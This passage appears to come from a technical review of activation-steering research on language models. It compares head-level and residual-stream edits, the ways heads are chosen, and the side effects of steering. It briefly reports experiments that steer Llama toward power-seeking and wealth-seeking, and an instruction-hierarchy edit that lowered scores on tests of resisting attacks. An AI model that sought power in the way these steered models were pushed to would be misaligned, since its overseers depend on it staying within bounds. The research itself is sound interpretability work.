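Steering with autoencoder features also has practical drawbacks. Feng and colleagues could test STA on only one of their three main models, because few model families have suitable autoencoders. Izawa and colleagues point out that features often capture individual tokens or local context, which makes them less suited to a persona that runs through a whole reply. They also cite Paulo and Belrose, who showed that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. A feature that steers well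 might therefore have no equivalent in another autoencoder for the same model.

### The comparisons side by side

These studies use different controls, and only Izawa and colleagues compare a head edit with a residual stream edit in the same layer and rate coherence at every steering strength.

| Study and narrow edit | Baseline | Dose | Side effects measured | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izawa and colleagues: three heads | Residual stream and attention output, same layer | Many strengths for each site | Coherence, MMLU, IFEval, perplexity | Heads best in 20 of 24 conditions; clearest for suppression |
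| *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*: heads chosen by probes | Residual stream, MLPs, random directions, prompting | Set separately for each site; number of layers differs | First-answer accuracy, shift in output distribution | Heads clearly best in Llama; small difference in Gemma |
| Sun, Yan and colleagues: weights of heads and neurons | Steering at every layer or at one layer | Strength varied; compared at equal accuracy on other tasks | Mathematics, programming and commonsense accuracy | Component edits usually best; some edits very broad |
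| Feng and colleagues: up to 100 dimensions | Residual stream and whole heads | Tuned for each method; AUSteer uses very large multipliers | Quality ratings for open-ended text | Dimensions best on average; heads about equal to the stream |
| STA, tested by Feng and colleagues: autoencoder features | Ordinary residual-stream steering | Tuned for each method | Quality ratings for open-ended text | Slightly better than ordinary steering, on one model |

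## Whether the choice of components matters

Editing three chosen heads may work better than editing the residual stream because those heads carry the concept, or because editing any three heads would disturb less of the network. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to apply the same kind of edit to heads chosen in different ways.

### Five ways of choosing heads

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran the largest such test, covering 16,200 settings on Qwen1.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and SOLAR-10.7B. They tried to make each model refuse harmless requests, criticise a haiku that the user claims to love, and answer in verse instead of prose. Each task had 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They ranked the attention heads by activation patching, attribution patching, zeroing each head, probe accuracy, or random order.

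They then steered the chosen heads in three ways. Difference in means adds the usual steering vector to a head's output. Overwriting replaces the output with a scaled average from the contrasting prompts. In the third, they trained an edit to produce the contrasting response. A reply counted as a success only if Llama-3.1-70B gave it top marks for the concept, relevance and fluency.

The table shows success rates averaged over all models, tasks, strengths and numbers of heads.

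| Ranking of heads | Difference in means | Overwriting | Trained edit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Probes | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Zeroing each head | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Choosing components by patching clearly beat choosing them with probes only when the edit was a difference in means. With the other two edits, patching led by three points or less. Ranking components by zeroing them also beat probes for difference in means, but it did worse than chance for the other two edits.

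Probes beat both patching methods in five of the 27 combinations of model, task and edit. Three involved overwriting, including verse in Qwen, where probes averaged 0.45 and activation patching averaged 0.20. The other two involved refusal in OLMo, where probes led 0.58 to 0.55 with difference in means and 0.31 to 0.24 with the trained edit.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report that patching's overall advantage is highly significant (p < 0.001). However, their test treats 3,240 settings as independent observations when they all come from three models and 150 pairs of prompts. The advantage is probably real for difference in means, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

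An average over so many settings also measures how robust a choice of heads is to changes in the settings, rather than how well it works once tuned. On the haiku task, steering a random 3% of heads was enough for complete success. The edit in that task only has to change whether the user seems to like the haiku, and many heads may be able to do that.

With the best settings, difference in means succeeded on at least 94% of prompts in every case except refusal in SOLAR, where it reached 64%. But the rankings and steering vectors came from the same prompts. On new datasets, the success rate was 40–80% for refusal, 20–80% for verse, and 10–30% for sycophancy. The new sycophancy prompts contained opinions from experts instead of remarks about a haiku, so the original edit may have captured something narrower than sycophancy.

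Adding the unscaled difference in means to every head often worked about as well as steering only the selected heads, on both the old and the new prompts, though steering every head sometimes made replies less fluent or relevant. On MMLU, steering every head at a strength of 1 reduced accuracy very little, while steering the heads chosen by the rankings that found the smallest effective sets tended to reduce it most.

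Steering strength is a likely reason. The best settings for selected heads steered between 1% and 9% of heads at six to ten times the normal shift. Steering every head at a strength of 1 gives each head roughly the shift that a real contrasting prompt would cause, so later layers receive a combination of activations fairly close to one they would normally receive. They would never otherwise receive ten times the normal shift from a few heads, so editing fewer heads doesn't necessarily disrupt the model less.

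### Random heads and rejected heads

A stricter test is to also edit the heads that the selection method rejected. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, using conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt that asks for English and a user who asks for French. The system prompt is supposed to take priority, but Llama-3.1-8B followed it only about 8% of the time.

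For each prompt, they calculated how much every head raises the logit of the most likely first token, $y$, by copying from each earlier token $t$:

$$c_t = A_{Tt}\; r_y^{\top} W_O W_V h_t$$

Here $T$ is the last position, and $r_y$ is the vector that converts the final activation into the logit for $y$. They selected the heads through which the user's instruction contributed more than the system's. They then multiplied the values that these heads copy from the system's instruction by 3.5, and those from the user's instruction by 0.25.

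The table gives averages over four versions of the test. An output counts as repetitive if any five-token sequence occurs more than twice.

| Heads edited | Follows the system prompt | Repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by contribution | 82% | 0.02% |
| Selected by gradient | 82% | 0.02% |
| All heads | 83% | 0.29% |
| Random half | 62% | 0.35% |
| All except those selected by contribution | 10% | 0.38% |

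The rejected heads contribute almost nothing to the intended effect, so the selected heads are the ones that matter for this edit. Editing all heads has nearly the same effect on the target as editing only the selected ones, since it includes them, but it produces 14 times as many repetitive outputs. Because the effects on the target are so similar, this is a fair comparison of selectivity. The practical difference is small, however, because even the worst option produced fewer than four repetitive outputs per thousand.

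The random set always contains half of the heads, however many the method selects, so the two sets don't match in size. Several heads in Llama share value vectors, so an edit intended for one head changes what the whole group copies and is less local than the list of selected heads suggests.

Selecting heads didn't prevent side effects when the instructions agreed and no correction was needed. Applying the method anyway lowered the average score on a broader benchmark from 55.6 to 53.6, and scores on the benchmark's two tests of resisting attacks fell by 8.6 and 7.5 points.

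### Where a fact is found and where an edit works

The older challenge to localisation comes from research on changing facts in a model's weights. In 2022, Meng and colleagues located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They gave a model a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", added noise to the subject's name, and restored one activation at a time to see which ones brought back "Seattle". Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers had large effects, which they used to justify editing MLP weights there.

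Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at different layers and how well an edit at each layer changed the fact. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at the layers with the largest effects, but they found almost no such relationship. Some layers were much better to edit than others, but the tracing result for a particular fact added very little to predictions of edit success based on the layer alone.

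This can happen even if tracing and editing both work correctly, because they measure different things. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation at some site, and $\delta$ the difference between that activation on two contrasting inputs. For small changes,

$$\text{effect of patching} \approx g \cdot \delta, \qquad \text{largest effect of an edit of length } \varepsilon \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert g \rVert$$

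Patching tests only the change $\delta$ that the two inputs happen to produce, whereas an editor can choose any direction, so patching and editing can rank sites in opposite orders. Suppose one site has $g = (3, 4)$ and $\delta = (4, -3)$. Patching it has no effect, because $g \cdot \delta = 12 - 12 = 0$, but the best edit of length 1 changes the output by 5. At a second site, with $g = (1, 0)$ and $\delta = (2, 0)$, patching changes the output by 2, but the best edit of length 1 changes it by only 1.

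The same reasoning may explain the results of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues. A difference-in-means vector is the average of $\delta$, so if the gradient is similar across prompts, the vector's effect at a head should be close to the average patching effect, and patching should be a good guide to where the vector will work. A trained edit's direction is learned by optimisation, so the edit can succeed at heads where the natural difference has little effect, and choosing heads by patching should help it less. This is the pattern in their data. It also fits Hase and colleagues' result, because the fact editors they tested optimise their changes too. The two findings are compatible, although Sankaranarayanan and colleagues contrast their success with that result.

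Later research on trained edits mostly supports this explanation. In 2025, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch optimised edits at given sets of heads and found that edits at random heads could be as effective as aligning the full model. They concluded that a successful edit is little evidence that its site encodes the behaviour. The same year, Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues studied unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a model. In their experiments, effective unlearning didn't depend on changing one particular set of parameters.

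Guo and colleagues reported a more favourable result for localisation in 2024. They restricted unlearning to the components that retrieve facts. They identified these by studying how the model recalls facts, rather than only by measuring each component's effect on the output. The unlearning was more robust when they changed the format of the questions or tried to retrain the model on the removed facts, and it had fewer side effects. So where an edit is made may affect how robust and selective it is, even when edits elsewhere can produce the same immediate change.

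### Selecting heads and cleaning the vector

Even in a selected head, the mean difference used for steering can mix the concept with something else. In *Locus*, Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) tested head selection and vector cleaning separately and together. They tried to reduce toxicity, make film reviews negative instead of positive, and suppress sycophancy in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the Mistral, DeepSeek and Llama families.

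They choose heads by the words each head promotes. For a set of words related to the concept, such as "terrible" and "wonderful" for reviews, they take the directions that raise those words' logits. They then measure how much of a head's output a few of these directions can reconstruct:

$$e = 1 - \frac{\lVert Y - UC \rVert^2}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

The columns of $Y$ are the head's outputs on a set of examples, $U$ contains the word directions, and $C$ gives the amount of each direction needed. A head whose output consists entirely of these directions scores 1. The method keeps heads that score more than two standard deviations above the average, which leaves 32 to 49 of about 1,000 heads. To clean the vector, the method keeps only the part that lies along the word directions selected for each head.

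The table shows each method's target score, with perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text in parentheses. The target score is the percentage of toxic replies, the percentage of positive reviews, or a sycophancy rating out of 100. Lower is better for both the target score and perplexity.

| Task and model | No steering | Residual stream | Residual stream, cleaned | Selected heads | Selected heads, cleaned |
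|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Mistral | 23.7 (7.2) | 6.0 (8.2) | 1.0 (10.1) | 0.3 (13.0) | 2.0 (8.2) |
| Toxicity, DeepSeek | 24.1 (10.7) | 4.2 (12.0) | 2.0 (14.5) | 3.6 (12.8) | 2.6 (13.5) |
| Toxicity, Llama | 13.2 (9.4) | 2.8 (11.2) | 2.4 (18.7) | 1.6 (12.1) | 2.0 (14.3) |
| Reviews, Mistral | 63.0 (6.8) | 25.4 (6.9) | 0.8 (7.9) | 1.2 (11.2) | 0.9 (11.6) |
| Reviews, DeepSeek | 65.8 (8.3) | 36.5 (8.4) | 2.9 (10.6) | 1.3 (12.9) | 0.7 (13.8) |
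| Reviews, Llama | 67.5 (8.5) | 31.8 (8.6) | 26.4 (10.5) | 7.0 (16.1) | 11.9 (13.6) |
| Sycophancy, Mistral | 66.5 (7.2) | 61.5 (7.4) | 61.8 (7.4) | 59.3 (8.3) | 52.0 (8.7) |
| Sycophancy, DeepSeek | 57.0 (10.7) | 41.5 (11.4) | 55.9 (10.9) | 31.5 (12.7) | 14.9 (20.4) |
| Sycophancy, Llama | 80.9 (9.4) | 82.5 (9.5) | 81.7 (9.4) | 82.2 (11.0) | 83.8 (11.4) |

Steering selected heads without cleaning the vector did better on the target than ordinary residual-stream steering in all nine rows, though no method reduced sycophancy in Llama. It also raised perplexity more in every row, so it is hard to say which was more selective. Head selection and cleaning together succeeded most clearly on toxicity in Mistral, where they left a third as many toxic replies as ordinary steering, with the same perplexity and slightly higher MMLU accuracy.

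The rule for choosing the steering strength probably favoured the head methods. Tallini and colleagues chose the strength with the best target score, as long as MMLU accuracy on validation data fell by no more than 1% and perplexity no more than doubled. Stronger steering of the whole stream reduced MMLU accuracy, whereas stronger steering of the selected heads mainly reduced fluency. The rule therefore allowed little loss of MMLU accuracy but much more loss of fluency. Izawa and colleagues found that MMLU can miss a collapse in coherence, so giving up fluency to preserve MMLU accuracy is not obviously better for conversation.

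Tallini and colleagues give only weak evidence for their claim that cleaning further protects the model's capabilities. Adding cleaning to head selection raised MMLU accuracy in six of nine cases and lowered it in three, always by less than one percentage point. It improved the target score in five cases and worsened it in four, though they mention only one case where it did worse.

Cleaning the vector sometimes worked without selecting heads. For film reviews in Mistral, steering the residual stream with the cleaned vector left only 0.8% of reviews positive, with a perplexity of 7.9. The two head methods had similar success but perplexities above 11. This supports the idea that an impure vector can cause much of the trouble with residual-stream steering. But cleaning helped little for reviews in Llama, and it made the residual-stream vector less effective against sycophancy in DeepSeek.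 Sycophancy may be harder to describe with a list of words, and Tallini and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only concepts that affect vocabulary.

How the heads were selected also mattered. Steering the same number of heads, but choosing them with probes, raised toxicity from 24% to 33% in DeepSeek. Tallini and colleagues explain that the concept can be read from many heads, but only a few write it strongly. Their selection method measures what a head writes but doesn't test its effect by intervening. Izawa and colleagues' persona heads usually had weaker effects than the full method, but Tallini and colleagues used only the strengths published for that method.

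The trade-off also appeared in a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Steering about 3% of its heads left 0.9% of reviews positive, while steering the residual stream left 38.7% positive. Perplexity rose from 5.8 to 9.2 with head steering but only to 5.9 with residual-stream steering.

### What a steering vector does to later heads

A vector added to the residual stream acts partly through later attention heads. It can change where a head attends, what the head copies, or both. Suppose an experimenter adds $v$ at every token position. Leaving out normalisation, the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ becomes

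$$(h_i + v)^{\top} W_{QK} (h_j + v) = h_i^{\top} W_{QK} h_j + h_i^{\top} W_{QK} v + v^{\top} W_{QK} h_j + v^{\top} W_{QK} v$$

The second and fourth terms on the right are the same for every $j$. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) show in *Don't Lose Focus* that these terms have no effect on attention, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged. Only $v^{\top} W_{QK} h_j$ can redirect attention.

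The vector also changes what the head copies. Since the attention weights sum to 1,

$$\sum_j A_{ij} W_V (h_j + v) = \sum_j A_{ij} W_V h_j + W_V v$$

Even a head whose attention doesn't change will therefore add an extra $W_O W_V v$ to the residual stream. If the experimenter steers only the response tokens, the head adds this term scaled by the fraction of its attention that goes to those tokens.

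Cheng and colleagues studied the downstream effects of vectors that make a model refuse in 2026, and a 2025 study examined vectors that elicit reasoning. They found that different vectors can act through interchangeable circuits, mainly by changing what attention heads write and sometimes through many heads together. A vector's origin may therefore matter less than which later components respond to it. If many heads respond together, patching them one at a time could reveal only small effects even though the vector's overall effect is large.

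This differs from the persuasion circuits, where changes in attention accounted for most of the decision heads' influence. The tasks are different, but the contrast shows that steering needn't change the model's behaviour in the same way a prompt normally does. A circuit that explains how an argument persuades a model may therefore be a poor guide to how a steering vector would make it agree.

Zeng and colleagues also had more success editing the values that attention heads copy than editing where the heads attend. Multiplying a token's value by 3.5 has the same immediate effect on a head's output as multiplying the token's attention weight by 3.5, except that changing the weight also changes the other tokens' weights, because they must all sum to 1. In their main test, editing attention made models follow the system prompt between 58% and 79% of the time, depending on the setting, and editing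 values did better in every setting.

### Heads that steer well and do damage

Luo and colleagues studied a kind of steering that works only by redirecting attention. It adds a vector $r$ to each head's query. With $k_j$ for the key at position $j$, $\lambda$ for the strength and $d'$ for the length of the key, the score of token $j$ changes by

$$\frac{\lambda\, r \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d'}}$$

Attention heads usually concentrate on a few tokens. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often moved attention from these important tokens to the rest. If an important token has four times the attention weight of an unimportant one, narrowing the gap between their scores by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ is enough to make the weights equal.

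To find the heads most at risk, Luo and colleagues took the differences $\Delta k$ between the keys of important and unimportant tokens on ordinary tasks, and computed

$$R = \frac{r^{\top}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta k\, \Delta k^{\top}\big]\, r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

A head has a high $R$ if a steering vector of fixed length would greatly change the score gap between important and unimportant tokens. Steering these high-$R$ "risk heads" had a stronger effect than steering the heads that best distinguished the concept, but it also caused larger losses on other tasks. Ranking heads only by how well they steer could therefore select some of the most harmful ones.

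Luo and colleagues found a better solution than turning off steering in the risk heads. They removed the directions most responsible for moving attention away from important tokens, and only in the 20% of heads with the highest $R$. The table compares their method, SKOP, with ordinary query steering in Llama-3.1-8B. A language model rated the first three behaviours from 1 to 4, and the other rows are percentages.

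| Measure | No steering | Query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.71 | 2.06 | 2.10 |
| Corrigibility | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Instruction following | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| Science questions | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| Common sense | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| Mathematics | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

The two methods steer about equally well, so their side effects can be compared fairly directly. SKOP avoided most of the damage on the other tasks while still steering every head. In the risk heads, the part of the vector that SKOP kept produced most of the steering effect, and the part it removed caused most of the damage. The useful and harmful effects were therefore easier to separate by direction within a head than by choosing different heads.

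However, when Luo and colleagues tried to stop the vector from changing attention at all, by removing the main directions along which keys vary, most of the steering effect disappeared too. They also chose strengths that maximised steering without regard to damage, so their results overstate the damage ordinary query steering would do at more cautious strengths. The problem they corrected may explain less of the damage from a residual-stream vector, because that vector changes keys, values and MLP inputs as well as queries.

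Ordinary query steering towards power-seeking damaged Llama's answers to mathematics problems. For example, the model sometimes answered that a problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although the price was in the prompt. With SKOP, it solved the same problem and then added a remark about gaining influence.

The difference also appeared in long texts. Luo and colleagues steered Llama to put its replies in quotation marks while it searched 16,000 tokens of text for a particular fact. Llama found the fact 98% of the time without steering, 88% with SKOP and 73% with ordinary query steering. At this length, SKOP also produced the quotation marks more often, 72% of the time compared with 36% for ordinary query steering.
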